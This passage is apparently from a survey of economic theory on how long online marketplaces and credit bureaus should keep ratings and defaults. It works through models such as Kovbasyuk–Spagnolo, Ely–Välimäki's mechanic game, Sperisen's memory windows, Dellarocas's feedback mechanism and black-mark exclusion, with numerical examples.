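Patient sellers who know their own quality might not wait for a bad rating to expire. A seller who has recovered could give a product away, at a cost of 1, to earn a good rating and re-enter the market. To deter this, the platform has to limit what a seller gains by returning early, so z can be no higher than φ/(m(θ − 1)). In the example, this means the platform can keep bad ratings for at most about 2.9 years, which leaves surplus roughly 15% below its best level. The limit does not apply to sellers who cannot afford a loss, such as borrowers with no money of their own.

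Sellers may also be able to make an effort that raises their chance of being good after the next reset. They will do so if the effort required is small enough. The incentive is weakest for a seller who has just received a bad rating, because the reward is furthest away. At the minimum retention period that keeps the market open, no seller has any incentive, because the price only just covers the cost and being good earns nothing extra. Bad ratings must therefore last longer than this minimum for any seller to make an effort.

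A monopoly platform that charges a fee on each sale would choose the same retention period as a benevolent one. It can set the fee high enough to collect the whole surplus, so it wants that surplus to be as large as possible. In the example, it would charge a fee of about 0.60 on a price of 1.60. But such a fee leaves sellers with no profit and so no reason to make an effort, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo do not model the fee and sellers' effort together.

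Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, are less optimistic about platforms that seek profit. Their platform labels each seller good or bad, and sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. An honest sale earns the seller r, which is less than 1, and cheating earns 1. The platform takes a commission c on every sale, including sales by cheats, so it can gain by labelling some cheats as good. If α is the chance that an honest seller gets the good label and β the chance that a cheat does, trade survives only while

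α(r − c) > β(1 − c)

Otherwise honesty is unprofitable and buyers stop buying. With r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and every honest seller labelled correctly, the platform can meet this condition and still label up to 46% of cheats as good. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that when accuracy is costly, the platform does best over a wide range of conditions by spending money both to recognise more honest sellers and to give more cheats the good label.

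The result changes when the platform can set its own commission. It then tends to choose a high one, which leaves honest sellers with thin margins. To keep them in the market, it often needs more accurate labels. This case is closer to Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's monopolist. The labels carry no history, so the model has no retention period. But deleting a bad seller's record early has much the same immediate effect as giving that seller a good label, and a platform with a fixed commission may well be tempted to delete records too soon.

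### When the bad rating was false

Because every rating in *Memory and Markets* is accurate, deletion there rescues only sellers with stale negative ratings. A small extension illustrates what false ones could do. Suppose that 5% of good sales receive a bad rating by mistake, and that every bad sale still receives one. Take a seller whom buyers believe to be good with probability 0.98. In the example, this is someone whose last good rating is four months old. After one bad rating, the probability falls to

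(0.98 × 0.05)/(0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.71

The product is still worth 1.42 to buyers, so the seller keeps selling, and the next sale will probably bring a good rating that resolves buyers' doubts about the seller.

Now suppose the platform never shows good ratings. The same seller has a blank record, and buyers think there is an 80% chance that the seller is good. One false bad rating lowers that chance to 17%, and the seller is locked out until the rating expires 6.9 years later. A seller who makes one sale a year and always delivers good quality would receive a false bad rating about once in 20 years of trading, and so spend about a quarter of the time locked out.

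Visible good ratings therefore protect sellers against false negative ratings, which is a reason not to follow the advice to delete them. A compromise may be possible in the example, because a seller survives one false negative rating if buyers can see a good rating from the previous ten months, and the platform can show good ratings for up to 1.6 years. Mistaken ratings would shift that limit somewhat. The compromise is harder if bad sales sometimes receive good ratings too, because buyers then need to see a longer run of good ratings before they feel sure of a seller. The example also leaves out sellers who change how they work to avoid looking bad.

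### The opposite advice: forget defaults, keep successes

In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2014) advise forgetting defaults and keeping repayments on record. They base this on a model of entrepreneurs who need a new loan for every project. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed. Risky ones succeed more often if they make an effort, and their projects are worth financing only if they do. Entrepreneurs never change type. When a project fails, the credit bureau leaves the failure off the record with probability q, as if the loan had never happened.

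If the bureau keeps every record, a single failure ends a borrower's access to credit, because it proves that the borrower is risky and lenders would have to charge so much interest that effort would no longer be worthwhile. If the bureau erases the failure, lenders can no longer tell the borrower from safe ones, so they charge less interest. The borrower then keeps more of the gains from success and again has a reputation to lose.

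Forgetting also weakens effort, because borrowers have less to fear from failure. Elul and Gottardi find that some forgetting is best when effort is a small burden, and can be best when the burden is moderate. When the burden is very large, risky borrowers make no effort anyway, and forgetting only prolongs bad lending. Erasing successes never helps, because it does nothing for a borrower who has failed.

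In the paper's numerical example, successful projects return 3 for every 1 invested, and risky borrowers succeed 43% of the time with effort and 33% without. When 5% of new borrowers are safe, the best policy is to forget 63.5% of failures. This example is favourable to forgetting because a project without effort loses almost nothing on average.

In a variant of the model, safe borrowers fail 5% of the time through bad luck, which is like reliable sellers getting undeserved negative ratings. The best share of failures to forget rises from 63.5% to 69%, because safe borrowers can now lose access to credit after several failures, and forgetting protects them. This supports the idea that forgetting helps reliable participants, though it is one example and the change is small. It also fits the illustration above, because these borrowers' successes stay on record as a buffer against failures.

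Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo respond that in their model, forgetting defaults while keeping repayments forever would close the market when average quality is low. Much of the disagreement is about whether people change. Elul and Gottardi say in a footnote that if borrowers' types could change, lenders would give old information less weight. The breakdown result shows why that may not be enough. Buyers do give old ratings less weight, but a seller with a bad rating still never looks better than average.

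The two papers also differ on whether the government must impose forgetting. Elul and Gottardi conclude that it must, because no lender would willingly ignore a default. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, a monopoly platform would delete records voluntarily because it profits from later sales.

The two models also differ in what a blank record means. In Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting is useful only if lenders will finance newcomers, whose records are blank. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's poor markets, buyers would refuse an average newcomer, and a blank record helps a seller only because the platform has deleted the good ratings of proven sellers. The case for deleting good records is therefore strongest where buyers would otherwise refuse newcomers. Where buyers would accept newcomers anyway, permanent good records cannot empty the market, and the protection they give against a false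 bad rating is a stronger reason to keep them.

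## Theory: when honest work looks bad

Honest work can leave a bad mark on a seller's record even when nobody misjudges or misreports it. When a mechanic replaces an engine, the old one may have been beyond repair or the mechanic may be padding the bill, and the customer may never find out which. Economists call such work a *credence service* because customers have to take the expert's word for what the job required.

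*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market for such a service in which a permanent public record drives good mechanics out of business. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, permanent records fail because sellers' quality changes. In *Bad Reputation*, quality never changes and every entry in the record is accurate. But some entries count against a good mechanic, much as a false negative rating would, and the mechanic will harm customers to avoid them.

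### The mechanic game

One mechanic serves a long series of motorists, each of whom comes once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth u to the motorist and the wrong one costs the motorist w, where w is larger than u. Staying away is worth 0. A motorist would therefore rather stay away than hire a mechanic whose repairs do not depend on the fault.

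A good mechanic gains and loses exactly what the motorist does, but also cares about future customers. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Each motorist can see whether earlier motorists hired the mechanic and which repairs they got, but not whether those repairs were right.

For example, let u be 1 and w be 2, and suppose motorists start out believing there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad. If good mechanics always repair honestly, hiring is worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad mechanic is at most 2u/(u + w), or two thirds. One tune-up proves the mechanic is good. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because bad mechanics replace engines twice as often as good ones. After one to five replacements in a row, the chance of a bad mechanic is 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. The sixth motorist stays away, and so does everyone after, because the record no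 longer changes.

If good mechanics kept repairing honestly, the record would do little harm. Only one in 32 would happen to start with five cars that all needed engines. But suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and the fifth car needs one too. An honest repair earns u now and nothing afterwards. A tune-up is the wrong repair and costs w, but it proves that the mechanic is good and so brings in u from every later motorist. If the mechanic values each customer's business at δ times that of the customer before, the wrong repair pays when

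δ > (u + w)/(2u + w)

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, derives this condition step by step. In the example the cut-off is 0.75, so without discounting, a mechanic who expects more than three further customers would choose the wrong repair.

The fifth motorist can work out that, after four replacements, a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either way the repair is right only half the time, so the fifth motorist stays away. The fourth replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, and a good mechanic will avoid it by doing a tune-up. So the fourth motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to the third motorist, the second and finally the first, who refuses to hire the mechanic even though there is a 90% chance the mechanic is good.

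This argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know is good. Without that assumption, motorists may hire occasionally, but Ely and Välimäki show that a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

### Why a rolling window does not help

If motorists could see only recent repairs, they would eventually stop seeing an old run of engine replacements. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, tested whether this would save the market. In his version of the model, each motorist sees what happened with the last T motorists, including any who did not hire the mechanic.

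A short enough window does no harm. In the example, a motorist who sees at most four past visits can never become more than 64% sure that the mechanic is bad, and so always hires. Good mechanics then have no reason to protect their records, and there is an equilibrium in which they repair every car honestly. But bad mechanics also keep all their customers, so motorists do no better than they would with no record.

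With a long window, the market fails just as it does with a permanent record. Sperisen proves this for a sufficiently patient mechanic whenever

T > (2 + w/u) × L − 1

Here L is an upper limit on how many engines a mechanic can replace, without any tune-ups, before motorists must stop hiring. In the example L is 16, not five, because it allows for good mechanics who sometimes replace engines needlessly, which makes each replacement weaker evidence that a mechanic is bad. With L at 16, a window of 64 or more visits is long enough for the market to fail.

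Sperisen calls the cause an "echo". Suppose motorists stop hiring a mechanic after a run of replacements. Once the replacements have left the window, a new motorist sees only a long series of refusals, infers that the earlier motorists had a reason to stay away, and stays away too. The next motorist sees that refusal as well, so the refusals continue after the evidence that caused them is gone. An echo can also help a mechanic, because motorists who see only hiring can infer that an earlier tune-up proved the mechanic good.

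In the previous section, deleting a bad rating worked because a restored seller looked the same as many good sellers. Here, the gap in the mechanic's business reveals the past. Hiding such gaps may weaken the echo, and some record-keepers do not show them. Sperisen mentions the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that reports the last 36 months of complaints about a firm but not how much business the firm did.

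For windows of intermediate length, from five to 63 visits in the example, the dissertation gives only an informal argument. If a refusal reveals that a motorist had strong evidence against the mechanic, others will refuse too. To prevent this, some motorists would have to refuse at random, so that a refusal was weaker evidence against the mechanic, and everyone would have to know at which points in the sequence this happened. Sperisen considers such coordination unrealistic. His later article, *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018), concludes that no window length gives motorists valuable information without also tempting the mechanic into harmful repairs.

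### Why fading memory can help

Sperisen also studies a kind of forgetting that resembles word of mouth. Each motorist learns what happened with the previous motorist with probability λ, with the one before that with probability λ², and so on. In the mechanic game, a good mechanic always repairs honestly if

λ < 1/(3δ)

For a very patient mechanic, the limit is about one third, so an average of 0.5 future motorists learn directly of each repair.

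The case λ = 1/3 shows why this works. Today's repair can affect a later motorist only if that motorist observes it or observes someone it has already affected. The next motorist observes the repair with probability 1/3. The probability that it reaches the one after that, either directly or through the next motorist's response, is at most 2/9. For the third it is at most 4/27. These limits add up to 1 over all future motorists, so on average a repair can influence at most one later visit. Influencing that visit can raise the mechanic's payoff by at most u + w, while a wrong repair lowers it by u + w immediately. If the mechanic discounts the future at all, honest repair is strictly better.

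With a window, past decisions keep influencing later ones indefinitely, even if motorists can see only one visit back, because each motorist sees what the previous one did. With fading, some motorists have heard nothing about the mechanic. They hire the mechanic because the prior is favourable, and the influence of earlier decisions ends there. A good mechanic who has been unlucky may therefore lose a customer or two but will not stay shut out of the market.

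But fading must be fast, because the market fails again if λ is close enough to 1. With further assumptions about how motorists behave, Sperisen can raise the limit for a very patient mechanic to between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on w/u.

Memory this short also gives motorists little information. Sperisen proves that they gain something from it, but in the example the gain is negligible. A motorist would need to hear of five engine replacements and no tune-ups to change their mind. When λ is 1/3, fewer than one motorist in eight million hears of five or more earlier visits. Even when λ is 1/2, about one in ten thousand does.

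Fading is more useful when motorists are more suspicious. If they initially believe there is a 55% chance that the mechanic is bad, hearing of a single engine replacement is enough to keep them away. With λ at 1/3, the second motorist's expected payoff is 0.192, compared with 0.175 without any record. However, a good mechanic loses the second customer one time in six.

A review site could imitate fading by taking down reviews at random. Sperisen shows that the result holds even if all motorists read the same online forum, as long as each post has a λ^k chance of still being visible k motorists later. With λ at 1/3, the forum would lose two thirds of its posts before each new motorist arrived. A published score with a forgetting factor differs from this kind of fading because every buyer sees it and every old rating still affects it a little.

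The theorem about fast fading applies to any seller who has one action that is always best in the short run, and it shows that such a seller will always choose that action. For the good mechanic that action is honest repair, so fast fading protects honest mechanics. But if a seller saves money by cutting corners, fast fading would remove that seller's reason not to.

Short windows can also do harm in some markets. Sperisen considers an established firm that can fight new competitors at a cost to itself. Some firms always fight, while others would rather give way. Suppose competitors can see only one period back and expect any firm that would rather give way to always do so. If such a firm fights once, the next competitor will assume it always fights and stay out. The one after that will see that nobody entered and also stay out. A single fight then deters competitors forever, so a patient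 firm will not simply give way as it would without a record.

### What a rating can do that a window cannot

Lorecchio and Monte (2023), in *Bad reputation with simple rating systems*, are more hopeful about the same problem. They show that simple rating systems can do better than keeping a full record or keeping none. They treat finite memory as a way to censor information, and study rules like those online platforms commonly use.

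This is consistent with Sperisen because the two analyses give the designer different choices. Sperisen's designer chooses how far back motorists can see, or how fast old records fade, but motorists still see the raw record. A rating system lets the designer decide what to announce. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) defines such a system as any rule that turns everything the platform has observed into one of a set of announcements. The platform can therefore act on a bad record without revealing what followed from it.

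A simple rule illustrates the advantage, though it is not Lorecchio and Monte's own. The platform divides a mechanic's work into blocks of five jobs. If all five were engine replacements, the platform shows a warning to the next two motorists and then starts a new block. Motorists see only whether there is a warning, not past jobs or refusals, and they don't know how many motorists came before them.

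With the numbers from the example, a good mechanic has no reason to cheat under this rule. A wrong tune-up costs 3 and at best keeps two customers, who are together worth at most 2. Two of every seven motorists who consider a bad mechanic see a warning, compared with one in 81 of those who consider a good one. A warning therefore means a 72% chance that the mechanic is bad, so motorists stay away. Without a warning the chance is 7%, so they hire the mechanic.

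Motorists' average payoff is 0.853 under this rule, compared with 0.850 with no record and 0 with a permanent one. The improvement over no record is small, and good mechanics lose about 1% of their customers. But no echo can start, because the warning ends after two motorists and later ones never learn that anyone stayed away. If the warning lasted for ten motorists, a patient good mechanic would do an unnecessary tune-up to avoid it. To set the right length, the platform needs to know roughly how much a wrong repair costs and how much a customer is worth.

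Ekmekci shows that well-chosen ratings can also help when sellers are tempted to provide poor quality. If buyers think the seller might be a type that always behaves well, some finite rating system keeps the seller's expected payoff close to the best a reputation could give, whatever has happened before. In such markets, the benefits of reputation eventually disappear if buyers can see every past signal.

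### Which markets have this problem

In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the conditions that produce this kind of failure. Customers must be free to stay away, and staying away must be the worst they can do to the seller. Customers who stay away must learn nothing about how the seller would have behaved. Good service must sometimes produce signals that bad service produces more often, and the seller must be able to avoid those signals by doing something customers don't want. The seller must also be patient.

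Bob's parcels do not fit these conditions well, because he can reduce his bad ratings by shipping faster or packing more carefully, and buyers like both. Ely and colleagues prove that their conditions fail if customers can only come or stay away, a visit can produce only two signals, and the signal determines how much the customer benefits. They believe a patient seller can then do well, but have not proved it. So for ordinary goods, the mechanic's dilemma is probably not a major reason for a platform to forget ratings. It matters more for doctors, lawyers, consultants and repairers, whose customers may not know what they needed.

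Telling later customers how the job turned out does not necessarily solve the problem. Ely and colleagues show that the market still fails for a sufficiently patient mechanic even if motorists receive very precise but imperfect information about whether earlier repairs worked. But their upper bound on what the mechanic can earn becomes very loose when customers can observe the mechanic's conduct almost perfectly, so better information may prevent this failure when the mechanic is only moderately patient.

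Good reviews can cause the same trouble as engine replacements. In another of their examples, students see a teacher's past evaluations before deciding whether to take a class. A few bad teachers manipulate their evaluations so that they always come out good, while an honest teacher sometimes gets a bad one. Good evaluations therefore become a sign of manipulation. A teacher can look more honest by getting worse ones, and if teachers are patient, nobody takes the class.

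One solution is for the mechanic to give customers money. If the gift is large enough that motorists would hire even a mechanic whose repairs had nothing to do with the fault, a good mechanic can give it once to prove they are good and then repair honestly. A smaller gift makes no difference. This works in the model because bad mechanics never give anything away, but a real cheat might well copy an introductory discount.

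It also helps if enough mechanics are honest on principle and would never do a wrong repair to protect their record. In the example, motorists always hire if at least a third of mechanics are like this. When both principled and bad mechanics are rare, the principled ones must far outnumber the bad ones to save the market. Sperisen cites a Gallup survey from December 2013 in which 69% of respondents rated the honesty and ethics of doctors as high or very high, compared with 29% for car mechanics and 20% for lawyers. These figures measure public trust, not the share of honest practitioners, but they suggest the problem may be worse in some professions than in others.

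Repeat custom can also help. Ely and Välimäki show that if the same motorist keeps returning to a mechanic, there is an equilibrium in which they do business. A village garage that depends on its regulars may survive a permanent record. The model is much closer to the situation of a motorway garage that sees most drivers only once.

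## Theory: does forgetting weaken the incentive to behave?

If bad ratings expire, a seller can cheat, wait for the rating to disappear, and cheat again. This moral hazard is the most obvious objection to forgetting.

But a seller loses profit while waiting for a bad rating to expire. Suppose cheating gains a seller g, an honest sale brings a profit of p, and a bad rating costs the seller the next T sales. Cheating then pays only if g is larger than p × T. Once the record lasts for more than g/p sales, lengthening it deters no further cheating and only increases what a reliable seller loses through a false rating. The calculation gets harder when careful sellers sometimes disappoint buyers too, and when buyers decide for themselves whether to refuse a seller.

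### How much a bad rating has to cost

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a market like eBay's. In each period a seller auctions one item and decides, after the buyer has paid, whether to make an effort that costs c. The item turns out bad, and worthless to the buyer, with probability α if the seller makes the effort and with a higher probability β otherwise. Buyers see only how many of roughly the last N ratings were bad. Each new rating replaces a randomly chosen old one, so a bad rating lasts for N sales on average.

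A seller who skips the effort saves c and raises the chance of a bad rating by β − α. To deter this, each bad rating must cost the seller at least c/(β − α) in future income. A seller who always makes the effort still gets a bad rating with probability α, and so loses on average, per sale,

α × c/(β − α)

Dellarocas proves that the best attainable outcome falls short by exactly this amount of the ideal case, in which sellers could bind themselves to make the effort every time. The entire loss comes from punishing honest sellers for bad luck, and it disappears if α is zero.

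The loss does not depend on N. Showing only the latest rating works as well as showing the last hundred, and even a complete history cannot do better. For example, suppose a good item is worth 2 to the bidder who sets the price, effort costs 1, α is 2%, β is 98%, and the seller values each sale 0.1% less than the one before. A bad rating then lowers the price by about 1.04 for one sale if N is 1, by 0.053 for about 20 sales if N is 20, and by 0.011 for about 100 sales if N is 100, so the total is nearly the same each time. The average loss is about 2% of the seller's ideal profit. If α were 10%, it would be 14%.

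In this model, then, a seller who cheats, waits and cheats again gains nothing, because the lower prices during the wait cancel out the saving. A longer record can even make deterrence harder. The result holds only if buyers value a good item at more than

c × (δ + N(1 − δ))/(δ(β − α)²)

where δ is the weight a seller gives to the next sale relative to the current one. With δ at 0.999, this minimum is 1.09 when N is 1 and 1.19 when N is 100. With δ at 0.95, the figures are 1.14 and 6.8, because much of a long punishment comes too late for an impatient seller to care about. If sellers can also shed a bad record by opening a new account, showing only the latest rating is strictly best.

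Buyers in this model never refuse a seller outright. They bid less after a bad rating because they expect less effort, and the seller does make an effort less often. As in Levine's model, a seller who got a bad reputation through bad luck may come to deserve it. The sellers have no rent to pay, so none of them goes out of business. A real shop might not survive the rule that shows only one rating, because a single bad rating cuts the next price by more than half. Spreading the same total reduction over 100 sales would be much safer for the shop.

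Dellarocas also compares the model with eBay data. If α is 1% and half of all buyers leave ratings, just under 1% of ratings should be bad, which is close to what Resnick and Zeckhauser found in a sample of 36,233 transactions. The match is weak support for the model, because the prediction follows largely from the assumed α. Buyers may also have withheld bad ratings for fear that the seller would retaliate.

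### When a longer window deters more

In Dellarocas's model, prices fall just enough to deter sellers from misbehaving. If buyers apply a fixed threshold instead, the length of the feedback window matters again.

*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies scores that average a seller's ratings over a fixed number of past sales. Aperjis and Johari look for the window that makes honesty the best strategy for the widest range of sellers. They find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more honest but high-quality sellers less honest.

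A calculation with the 95% threshold from the arithmetic section shows how both effects can arise, although it is simpler than their model. A seller who expects to be honest in future will also be honest now if

g ≤ p × d × P × (δ + δ² + … + δ^N)

Here g is the gain from cheating, p is the profit on a sale, and d is how much cheating raises the chance of a bad rating. P is the chance that one more bad rating pushes the seller below 95%. A longer window adds terms to the sum but lowers P for most sellers, because each rating counts for less.

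The table shows P multiplied by the sum, which is the number of sales a seller loses because of one extra bad rating, with later sales discounted.

| Seller | Window of 20 | Window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% bad ratings when honest, patient (δ = 0.99) | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 4% bad ratings when honest, impatient (δ = 0.95) | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 2% bad ratings when honest, patient (δ = 0.99) | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The long window deters the patient seller with 4% bad ratings more strongly than the short one. It typically already holds four bad ratings, and the sixth takes the seller below the threshold, so the seller has little room to cheat. The short window works better for the impatient seller, who hardly cares about the later part of the punishment.

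A seller with 2% bad ratings typically has only two in the long window and can get three more without falling below 95%. One act of cheating will probably go unpunished, so the better seller has less reason to stay honest. In a window of 20, a second bad rating takes a seller below 95%, so even a very good seller has little room to cheat. A platform could reduce that room in the long window by raising the threshold, but reliable sellers would then fall below it by chance more often.

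### Building a reputation and spending it

Every seller in Dellarocas's model is an opportunist, and buyers know it. *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009) studies a seller who may be an opportunist or someone who never cheats. Each buyer sees only what the seller did in the last K periods.

The opportunist then goes through much the same cycle that the objection predicts. After K honest periods, the opportunist's record matches that of a seller who never cheats, so buyers trust the opportunist, who then cheats. For the next K periods, buyers can see the bad act and know what kind of seller they face, but they trust the seller more as it ages, because a seller who is close to a clean record has more to lose by cheating again. Once the bad act is no longer visible, the next buyer doesn't know about it, trusts the seller fully and is cheated.

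With a complete record, the first act of cheating would permanently expose the opportunist. Liu and Skrzypacz find that limited records guarantee the seller a minimum payoff from any point in the game, not just from the start, because K honest periods will clear even the worst record. This guarantee helps a reformed seller as much as one preparing to cheat again.

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) reaches a more favourable result by changing one assumption. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that cheating is at least as tempting when buyers trust the seller as when they do not. Pei assumes that trust makes cheating less tempting and gives the example of customised goods. Customising an order costs the seller c more than supplying standard goods. If the buyer returns part of the order, the seller loses a further v, because other customers pay less for goods made to someone else's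 design.

Under this assumption, a seller never benefits from cheating when their record is clean and restoring it later. To restore it, the seller would have to customise goods for distrustful buyers, at a cost of c + v each time. A seller willing to do that would have been even more willing to keep customising for trusting buyers at a cost of c. Buyers can therefore rely on a clean record, however short it is. As long as buyers see at least one past period, a patient seller can earn about as much in every equilibrium as a seller known to be honest.

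Pei also finds that buyers can count on their best outcome only if K is small enough. With a larger K, more buyers see each bad act, but each has less reason to act on it, because buyers see how often the seller cheated in the last K periods but not when. If a seller cheats once every K periods, each buyer sees exactly one bad act and puts the chance of being the next victim at 1/K. Suppose buyers keep a whole order whenever they are at least 80% sure of getting customised goods. With a K of 20, the risk to each buyer is only 5%, so the seller can continue cheating at this rate indefinitely. With a K of 4, the risk would be 25%, so buyers would send goods back and the seller would do better to stay honest.

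Bob's market probably fits Liu and Skrzypacz's assumption better than Pei's. Posting a parcel on time costs him the same whether or not the buyer trusts him, so he has no special reason to be more honest with trusting buyers. With a short record, there is therefore a real risk that sellers of ordinary goods will repeatedly build a reputation and then exploit it, though they must make K honest sales for every dishonest one.

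In all these models, records fade by a rule that applies to every seller. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) shows that the effects are much worse if sellers can remove their own bad ratings. In its model, opportunists can erase a bad rating for less than it costs to supply good quality, for example by bribing the buyer or threatening to sue. Honest sellers never do this. Since any seller can have a spotless record, only the length of a good record is evidence of honesty, and buyers distrust sellers whose good records are short. If sellers stay in the market for long enough, even a small share of opportunists wipes out nearly all the benefit of building a reputation. Shortening honest sellers' records helps only if honest sellers are common.

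### How long a temporary exclusion must last

*Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) models sellers whose temptation to cheat varies from sale to sale. An honest sale earns the buyer and the seller 1 each. If the seller cheats, the buyer loses 1 and the seller earns 1 + x, where x is the temptation in that sale. Each seller survives to the next period with probability s. Cheating leaves a black mark with probability 1 − r, and an honest sale leaves one by mistake with probability q. Buyers trust a seller if they expect honesty at least half the time.

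If the record is only a tally of black marks, exclusion has to be permanent. Buyers cannot tell whether a mark is recent or whether the seller has already been punished for it, so they trust only sellers with fewer than a certain number of marks. Sellers become more careful as they approach this limit. Adding the total number of past sales to the record does not raise the highest limit buyers can allow. A seller's caution depends on how many marks remain before exclusion, so if buyers allowed more marks to sellers with long histories, those sellers would cheat too often.

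For exclusion to be temporary, the record must let buyers keep a seller out for at least T periods after each mark, where

T = log(1 − (1/s − 1)/((1 − r − q) × G/m − q))/log s

rounded up to a whole number. In this formula m is the median temptation. G is 1 plus the average amount by which temptation exceeds m, counting smaller temptations as zero.

Suppose s is 0.98, temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 30, and the record contains no errors. Buyers must then see at least four periods of the record. If they could see only the last three, no seller would have enough to lose, so buyers would trust nobody. One rating was enough in Dellarocas's model because buyers pay more for effort than it costs the seller. Here a typical temptation is worth 15 times the profit on an honest sale, so losing a single sale is too small a penalty. Four periods are enough only because a trusted seller can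 also look forward to larger temptations later.

The punishment can also end without deleting marks. Aperjis and colleagues show that a score with a forgetting factor works if the system counts every period without a new mark as clean, even when the seller sold nothing, so that the score improves while the seller waits. A permanent record can also work if it counts refusals as well as marks, so that buyers can readmit a seller who has sat out T periods for each mark. This requires buyers to treat a refusal as part of the punishment, but in Sperisen's model of the mechanic they treat it as a warning and refuse again.

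### Why buyers may readmit cheats too soon

Buyers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, examine this problem using lenders who can see a borrower's defaults for only K periods.

A borrower whose only default is K periods old has as much to lose from a new default as someone with a clean record, because the old default will disappear from the record next period. A lender who can see the date will therefore make the loan, so exclusion lasts one period less than planned. But then a borrower whose default is K − 1 periods old is about to regain credit, so lenders will want to lend to that borrower too. The same reasoning keeps shortening the exclusion until default has no consequences, and then nobody lends.

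The solution is to give lenders less information, showing them only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last K periods. A borrower about to regain credit then looks the same as one who has just defaulted. The recent defaulter would probably default again, because another default would hardly extend the long exclusion they already face. Lenders cannot tell the two apart, so they refuse both.

This works only if the exclusion is not too long. Suppose that borrowers repay if a default would add at least ten periods to their exclusion, and default otherwise. A borrower who defaults again j periods after the last default adds j periods to the exclusion. Those who last defaulted one to nine periods ago would therefore default again, and the rest would repay. If the exclusion lasts K periods, nine in K locked-out borrowers would default. K has to be at least 10 to deter default in the first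 place. If lenders want at least even odds of repayment, K can be at most 17, because with a longer exclusion at least half of the locked-out borrowers would repay and lenders would stop refusing them.

In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, hiding dates keeps lenders from being too forgiving, as they are when they know the date of a default. An old default in this model is no evidence of how a borrower will behave once readmitted. Hiding dates has a different purpose in *Memory and Markets*, where buyers who know a seller's history stay away for too long.

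### When some of the bad ratings are false

In Liu and Skrzypacz's model and both of Pei's, buyers see what the seller actually did unless the seller has erased it. These models contain no undeserved bad ratings, so they cannot show how long a punishment should last when some ratings are wrong. Bhaskar and Thomas include borrowers who default because they cannot pay. Lenders exclude these borrowers for as long as they exclude those who default on purpose, which is a reason to choose the shortest exclusion that still deters deliberate default.

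Dellarocas's model includes both bad luck and mistaken ratings. Suppose 5% of buyers in the earlier example report the opposite of what they received. An honest seller then gets a bad rating on 6.8% of sales instead of 2%. Because a bad rating is now weaker evidence of cheating, each one has to cost the seller 1.16 instead of 1.04. The average loss rises from about 2% to 8% of the seller's ideal profit. The platform can still choose whether to spread the loss from each bad rating over a few sales or many.

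Unrated sales also make each punishment larger. Dellarocas finds that the best policy is to count a missing rating as a good one. If only half of disappointed buyers leave a rating, an honest seller gets half as many bad ratings, but the penalty for each must be twice as large. The average loss stays the same, but the risk to a seller with few savings goes up.

In the black-mark model, mistakes make the exclusion longer. The table uses the formula above, the same temptations and survival rate, and the assumption that every act of cheating leaves a mark. The last column is for a seller who never cheats but is locked out by buyers for the minimum period after each false mark.

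| Honest sales that leave a false mark | Minimum exclusion | Share of time a seller who never cheats is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 periods | 4% |
| 5% | 5 periods | 20% |
| 10% | 6 periods | 38% |
| 20% | 24 periods | 83% |

When mistakes are common, honesty does little to keep a seller in the market, so only a severe punishment makes honesty worthwhile. If the mistake rate is above about 22%, no exclusion is long enough to deter cheating. Quick forgiveness would help reliable sellers most when mistakes are common, but that is also when it deters cheating least.

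Tolerating several marks before excluding sellers permanently can protect honest sellers better than excluding them briefly after every mark. When 1% of honest sales leave a false mark, Aperjis and colleagues calculate that buyers who see only a seller's total number of marks can allow up to 11 before permanent exclusion. Sellers survive for 50 periods on average, so fewer than one in 100,000 of those who never cheat would collect 11 false marks. If every mark instead led to a four-period exclusion, the same sellers would be out of the market 4% of the time. Under either rule, a seller with a clean record may still cheat in nearly half of all sales.

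The two approaches can also work together. Aperjis and colleagues suggest that buyers might overlook a few marks in a row and then impose a temporary exclusion longer than the minimum. Under such a rule, Alice's mistake alone would not exclude Bob, and if several false ratings did, he could return after the exclusion ended.

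## Simulated marketplaces and agent networks

Computer scientists began simulating forgetting soon after Jøsang and Ismail added it to the beta score. In *Simulating the Effect of Reputation Systems on E-markets*, Jøsang, Hird and Faccer (2003) had software agents trade with one another using that score. The agents adapted best to changing market conditions when feedback had a limited life. This supports forgetting where sellers or markets change, but Bob's problem does not come from such changes.

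Two years later, Fan, Tan and Whinston, in *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, argued for forgetting as a way to keep sellers honest. They objected to eBay's running total and Amazon's average because one more rating hardly changes the score of a seller with a long history. Suppose each rating is +1 or −1, and buyers pay in proportion to a seller's average rating, with a fully trusted seller getting the full price. Suppose also that cheating saves the seller 30% of the full price, and that the seller values each sale 5% less than the one before. By their formula, the seller stays honest for about 110 sales before starting to cheat. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one act of cheating would cost the seller about 1.3 times the full price in future income, however long the seller's record.

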